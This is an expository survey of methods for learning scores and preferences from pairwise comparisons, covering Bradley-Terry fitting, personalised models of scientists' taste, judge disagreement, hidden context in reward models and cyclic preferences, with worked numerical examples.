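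In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method comparable to one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Choosing a good idea is only part of that task, so poor experiments may also explain the result.

### Learning one scientist's taste

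Citations can at best teach a model what a whole community favours, but scientists disagree about what is worth doing. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the preferences of individual quantum computing researchers from 15 comparisons per person. That is too few to train a network from scratch, so they started from a shared base and learned only how each person differs from it.

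A language model grades every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony (how few separate parts the method needs), depth and algorithmic complexity. The grades are the same for everyone, and what differs between people is how much each criterion counts. If x₁ to x₆ are proposal A's grades minus proposal B's, then

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + adjustments from rules

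P(A over B) = σ(U)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of named features. The rules cover preferences that depend on context, such as valuing novelty only when a proposal also gives a detailed analysis.

Suppose A beats B by 2 grades on generality and loses by 2 on novelty, with the other grades equal. If the shared weights are 0.5 for generality and 0.4 for novelty, U is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the model gives A a 55% chance of being chosen. For a researcher whose choices raise the weight on novelty to 0.9, the same grades give U = 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8, which lowers the chance to 31%.

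To build the base, Fan and colleagues had three language models choose between proposals with the benefit of hindsight. The models saw the completed research, later citations and how other scientists had used the work. The system that grades new proposals cannot have such evidence, so the researchers used it only to improve the instructions:

1. A language model grades proposals, or predicts the winner of a pair, from what was known when each proposal was made.
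2. The program finds where its answers differ from those made with hindsight.
3. A second model, which can see what happened later, looks for the cause and revises the grading guide, the rules or a set of notes on past cases.
4. The program rejects revisions that give away later outcomes, and keeps the others only if they improve results on different proposals.

For example, the grader often gave full marks for novelty to new combinations of known methods. The revised guide reserves full marks for a new basic component or formal idea. Such revisions reduced the grader's average error from 0.216 to 0.183 points, measured against grades that a language model had given with hindsight.

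The program then starts from the shared weights and adjusts them to fit a researcher's 15 choices. It adds a personal rule only if the rule corrects its prediction for at least one choice when that choice is left out of the fitting, and makes none of its correct predictions wrong. This guards against adding a rule to explain one odd answer.

Seven researchers made 15 choices for training and 10 for testing. The score is the share of test choices predicted correctly in both orders, weighted by the researcher's confidence. A choice made with 95% confidence counts as 0.9, and one made with 60% confidence counts as 0.2.

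The full method scored 0.693, compared with 0.642 for the best rival method and 0.479 for GPT-5.5 with the researcher's 15 choices in its prompt. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is partly unfair because a prompted model can lose points by changing its answer when A and B are swapped. In Fan and colleagues' method, the swap only changes the sign of U, so the answers are always consistent and even random weights would score about 0.5.

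Nearly all of the final score came from the shared base, which scored 0.680 with no personal information. Adjusting the weights to each researcher left the score at 0.679, and adding personal rules raised it to 0.693. With only 70 test choices, one more correct prediction would produce about the same gain. Replacing the base with Tong and colleagues' judge lowered the final score to 0.644, and using a general-purpose judge lowered it to 0.583, so the choice of base affected the score more than personalization did.

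Other results are more favourable to learning from the individual. With a smaller language model, the score rose from 0.538 before any personal choices to 0.613 after all 15, though it had reached 0.648 after 13. Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five, where no shared score can predict both people correctly. Adjusting the weights predicted both choices correctly on one of the five, and adding rules did so on three. Over all ten pairs, correct predictions rose from four to eight for one researcher but fell from seven to six for the other.

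Fan and colleagues also let 20 researchers in quantum computing, computer science, statistics and medicine explore proposals with the system. It mixed recommendations from their personalised method with those from a language model given the same history in its prompt, without showing which was which. Each proposal was scored from 0 (the researcher ignored it) to 3 (they adopted it). When the two methods recommended different proposals and one scored higher, the personalised method's proposal won 68.4% of the time. Its average lead, counting ties, was only 0.125 points. Unlike the tests of Scientific Thinker, this one measured what scientists chose to pursue. But it did not include recommendations from the shared base alone, so the advantage may have little to do with what the system had learned about each person.

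## What the score means when judges disagree or the model is wrong

Two of the quantum computing researchers made opposite choices on half of the pairs they both judged, so no single score can match both people's choices. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to their pooled choices would still produce a score. The model also produces a score when one judge's choices form a cycle, or when the chance of winning does not follow a logistic curve.

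### The closest fit

Let p be the true chance that a judge picked at random prefers A to B, and let q be the chance that a fitted model gives. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is the same as minimising the average, over all the comparisons in the data, of

p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is the KL divergence for a single choice. It is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves further from p. Given enough data, fitting finds scores that match every p if such scores exist. Otherwise, it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences, with more weight on pairs that judges compare often.

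Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 75% of the time. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the closest model gives the items equal scores. If they compare A with C only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the closest model puts A about 0.81 above B and B the same amount above C. It then predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, although A wins only 25% of the time. The scores differ between the two cases only because the judges compared the pairs at different frequencies.

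In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of preferences so that no score could reproduce them, but kept the best-fitting score the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the best-fitting score for both the original and the altered preferences. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More data brings the learned scores closer to the best-fitting score, but does not remove the error in the best-fitting score itself.

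The logistic curve may also be wrong. Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell (2025), in *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons*, keep one score per item but learn from the data how two scores determine the chance of winning. They applied this method to 11 real datasets. The curves for five human games resembled each other, as did the curves for dominance contests in four groups of animals. The curves for two academic hiring datasets were more like the animal curves than the game curves.

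The gap between two scores also depends on how consistent the judge is. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) use comparisons to learn how plausible an expert considers different values of an unknown quantity. They note that recovering these plausibilities exactly requires knowing both the type and the amount of noise in the expert's choices. In their model, an expert who considers one value twice as plausible as another picks it 67% of the time. So does an expert who considers it four times as plausible but whose choices are twice as noisy. Both experts rank the values in the same order, but a researcher who wants the ratio has to measure the noise separately.

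### Large gaps and linked comparisons

Pukdee and colleagues identify two conditions for learning a score from few comparisons. One is that the true gaps between items' scores are large, because the learned score puts two items in the right order whenever the error in their learned gap is smaller than the true gap. In simulations with 16 items, they spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order, which widened the smallest gaps. This raised accuracy, most of all when there were few comparisons.

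The other condition is that the comparisons link the items well. To measure this, Pukdee and colleagues take any two score functions and compute

(average squared difference between their gaps on the compared pairs) / (variance, over all items, of the difference between their scores)

The connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is close to zero, two score functions can make almost the same predictions for the pairs in the data and still give the items very different scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the error that is inversely proportional to the connectivity.

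Suppose examiners compare essay A with B and essay C with D, but never compare an essay from one pair with an essay from the other. A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons, and C beats D equally often. The scores of A, B, C and D could be 1.10, 0, 1.10 and 0, or they could be 11.10, 10, 1.10 and 0. Both sets fit the data equally well, but A and C are equal in the first, while A is almost certain to beat C in the second. The connectivity is zero, and more comparisons within each pair would not show which set is right. A penalty on large scores, such as the one in MolSkill, hides this problem by giving both pairs the same average score, although no examiner has compared essays across the pairs.

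Comparing B with C would link the groups, but every gap between them would then depend on that one comparison. A would lead D by 3.30 if B beat C in 3 of 4 trials, but by only 1.10 if B won 1 of 4.

A model that computes scores from features can use comparisons in one group to help score items in another, because the same weights apply to both. But to learn how much each important feature matters, it needs compared pairs that differ in that feature. If examiners only compare essays of equal length, the data cannot show how much length matters.

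Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on real data. They trained four copies of a simple reward model, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, then tested all four on new pairs from UltraFeedback, which covers general requests.

| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
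| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets concentrate on safety, so they contain few of the distinctions that matter in the test. SHP did better than either despite its smaller gaps, which fits the theory. But UltraFeedback had an advantage because it matched the test, and HH-RLHF had slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having almost four times the connectivity. Four datasets are too few to show how well connectivity predicts results.

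### Pooling judges who disagree

Suppose 60 judges rank three items A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. Every judge compares every pair.

| Pair | Judges who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |

A wins 60 + 60 = 120 comparisons, B wins 40 + 100 = 140 and C wins 40. The fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B has the highest score, although 60% of the judges prefer A to B.

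This happens because the best-fitting scores make each item's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. So when judges compare every pair equally often, items with more wins get higher scores. Ranking items by wins gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each judge gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. A gets 120 points, B 140 and C 40.

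B is a defensible winner, since no judge ranks it last and 40 judges rank A last. But a developer who pools comparisons adopts this voting rule without choosing it, and the result can depend on which pairs the judges see. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves that the two rankings match when every pair has the same number of votes, and warns that they may not otherwise. In this example, A gets the top score if no judge compares B with C.

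Removing C altogether also puts A first. Someone who wants B to win can therefore enter C, which everyone ranks below B, to earn B extra points. A's 60 supporters can respond by lying. If they all claim to rank C above B, B drops to 80 points and A wins with 120.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of the Borda result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the score function, such as the judge's identity, instructions or mood. Given enough pairs sampled uniformly at random, the learned score ranks items by their average chance of being preferred to another item.

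One hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which supports low-income students. If the chatbot is trained with a reward model fitted to users' choices, it learns not to mention the grant, even though some students may not be able to afford college without it.

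Suppose including information about the grant in an answer lowers the benefit to each high-income student by 1 point and raises it for each low-income student by 20, and 80% of users have high incomes. The information raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but 80% of users choose the answer without it. If the low-income students gained only 2 points each, the information would lower the average by 0.4 points, but every user would make the same choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it uses.

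The learned score generally still ranks items by their average benefit if the effects of hidden context vary independently from item to item and have the same distribution for every item. Ordinary inconsistency in a judge may come close to meeting these conditions, but a split between rich and poor students does not. The Borda count also gives less weight to extreme preferences, which is an advantage if the people who hold them want something dangerous.

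### Learning a distribution of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to learn a range of scores for each item. In one version, a network outputs an average μ and a spread σ for each item, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the share of the area under a normal curve that lies below x. The model is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated fluctuations, except that the spread also includes differences between judges. A second version gives each item a probability for every score on a fixed scale.

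In the example with 100 judges, suppose A has an average of 3 and a spread of 10, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.25. The formula predicts that A beats B 58% of the time, A beats C 62% of the time and B beats C 99.8% of the time, close to the real 60%, 60% and 100%. A has the highest average, but its wide spread shows that judges disagree about it. A developer can decide whether to favour A or the safer B.

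Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, where half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. The model was not given labels for the two kinds. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from the answers rather than from hidden context. For the first version, this share was 0.89 with only the helpfulness data, 0.77 with only the harmlessness data and 0.53 with both. The drop shows that the method can detect an unlabelled conflict in the data.

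They then used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. With the second version of the method, the researchers ranked answers by the 1st percentile of their scores, so an answer had to score well even in an unfavourable context. The rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

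This caution works better for safety than for the college example. Including information about the grant scores −1 in the worst case and omitting it scores 0, so the cautious rule would also omit it.

Other models use the judges' identities. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several that give each judge u a reliability γ_u:

P(judge u prefers A to B) = σ(γ_u(s(A) − s(B)))

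A careful judge gets a high γ, and a careless one gets a γ near zero. But all the judges share one score, so a careful judge with unusual taste may look like a careless one.

A mixture model instead assumes several groups of judges, each with its own scores. If the data do not record who made each choice, they may not be enough to identify the groups. With three items and two groups, the model has five unknowns (two score gaps per group plus the size of one group), but the data give only three percentages, one for each pair. With five items, there are ten percentages for nine unknowns. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof that comparing every pair among five or more items identifies two groups, apart from exceptional cases. Recording who made each choice makes this easier and also allows a separate score for each person, as in the study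 of quantum computing researchers.

### Cycles in one judge's choices

A single judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) describes Kendall and Smith's measure of this inconsistency, which counts the sets of three items whose comparisons form a cycle. Sets of three are enough because any longer cycle includes three items that form a cycle themselves. A judge who chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets, on average.

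One cycle is weak evidence against a score. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with A 1 point above B and B 1 point above C. The judge will still produce a cycle by chance about 13% of the time. Researchers therefore ask for each comparison many times and look for cycles in what the judge usually chooses.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) reanalysed two experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. On average, a participant's usual choices formed a cycle in 20.6% of the possible cases in one experiment and 15.4% in the other.

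They used how long people took to choose to separate real cycles from noise. People choose slowly and inconsistently when two options seem almost equal, so a cycle that comes from noise should include at least one slow choice. All the choices were fast in 54% of the cycles in the first experiment and 90% of those in the second. By this rough test, 11% to 14% of the possible cases were cycles that noise does not easily explain. People often accepted a series of slightly smaller prizes in return for slightly better odds, then gave up all the gain in odds at once for a much larger prize.

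Economists and psychologists still dispute how common real cycles are. *Risky decision making* uses different lotteries and a model that allows for random errors, and finds very few participants, if any, with truly cyclic preferences. Choosing between lotteries is unlike an expert's daily work, so neither result shows how often chemists or examiners have cyclic preferences.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) gives a reason to expect some cycles in experts' judgments. Items often have several aspects, and different aspects may decide different comparisons. An examiner might judge two essays by their arguments when those differ clearly, and by their style when the arguments are about equal.

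### Models that allow cycles

To represent a cycle, a model needs a function v(A, B) of both items together. The function is positive if the judge prefers A, and v(B, A) = −v(A, B). The Bradley–Terry model is the special case v(A, B) = s(A) − s(B).

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits pairwise preferences into a part that a score can represent and a circular part. Suppose v is 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. If a score could represent these preferences exactly, the last number would be 2.0, the sum of the first two. The score part puts A 0.5 above B and B 0.5 above C, so A is 1.0 above C. The circular part adds 0.5 to A over B, to B over C and to C over A, which reduces A's lead over C to 0.5. The judge still ranks the items A, B, C, so preferences can have a circular part without forming a cycle.

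*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2017) represents each item by several numbers instead of one, so the model can learn that A is strong against B but weak against C.

These models need more data and are harder to use. With 100 items, a score model has 99 free parameters, while a model with a separate probability for every pair has 4,950, according to Fang and colleagues' general formula. Tesauro's program could score 20 possible moves once each and play the best, but a pairwise model would have to make 190 comparisons, and every move might lose to some other move. Items can still be ranked by their average chance of winning, but that ranking depends on which rivals are in the set. A developer who wants to train another model also no longer has a fixed quantity for training to increase.

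### When one score is good enough

A single score can be wrong about some preferences and still be the best model to use. If the circular part is small, as in the example above, the score still predicts every winner correctly and misstates only the strength of each preference. When most items appear in only one comparison, as in many reward-model datasets, there is too little data to estimate cycles separately. A single score may then predict new choices better than a model that includes cycles, because it fits less of the noise.

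How much the errors matter depends on how the score is used. In the example with 100 judges, the fitted score correctly predicts 200 of the 300 choices (67%), while the best possible prediction for each pair would get 73%. That difference may be harmless when sorting a long list into promising and unpromising items, since both methods put C last. When choosing one winner, it determines whether A or B is chosen. Training a model to maximise the score depends mostly on the top of the ranking, where such an error does the most harm.

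### Three questions behind one accuracy figure

Researchers usually test a learned score by how many held-out choices it predicts correctly. That figure combines three things: whether the score predicts a given judge's choices, whether the judges share a standard, and whether that standard is right about the world.

When each pair goes to only one judge and the score predicts 70% of new choices, the score may be poor, or the judges may disagree too often for any score to do much better, as was probably the case with MolSkill. To tell which, researchers have to show some pairs to the same judge twice and some to several judges, as the Novartis pilots did.

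A model can predict the shared part of a standard even when individual judges do not always agree. For *In Defense of Metrics* (2023), Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues had 622 hydrology experts judge more than 14,000 pairs of simulated river flows. Each expert saw two simulations plotted against the measured flow and chose the closer match, or called them equally good or equally bad. When several experts judged the same pairs, the researchers found significant inconsistency in their answers. Where the experts did agree, the researchers could predict their choice from standard formulas for the error of a simulation.

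Judges can agree with each other, or be individually consistent, and still be wrong about the world. Backgammon experts made the same inferior opening moves for 30 years. *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input* describes an experiment with a known correct order, which let the researchers separate judgements that contradict each other from those that are consistent but wrong. If the correct order is A, B, C and a participant always answers as if it were A, C, B, a score fitted to the answers will predict them perfectly but rank B and C in the wrong order.

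Few fields have a known correct ranking. The hydrologists had the measured flow, but they still had to decide which departures from it mattered. When Gauch and colleagues asked them to concentrate on periods of low flow, formulas designed for low flow were poor predictors of which simulation they would choose. The experts may have noticed something the formulas don't measure, or they may have misjudged small differences on a chart. Because more comparisons cannot show which, finding out would take evidence from outside the charts, such as which simulations lead to better decisions about water supply in a drought.
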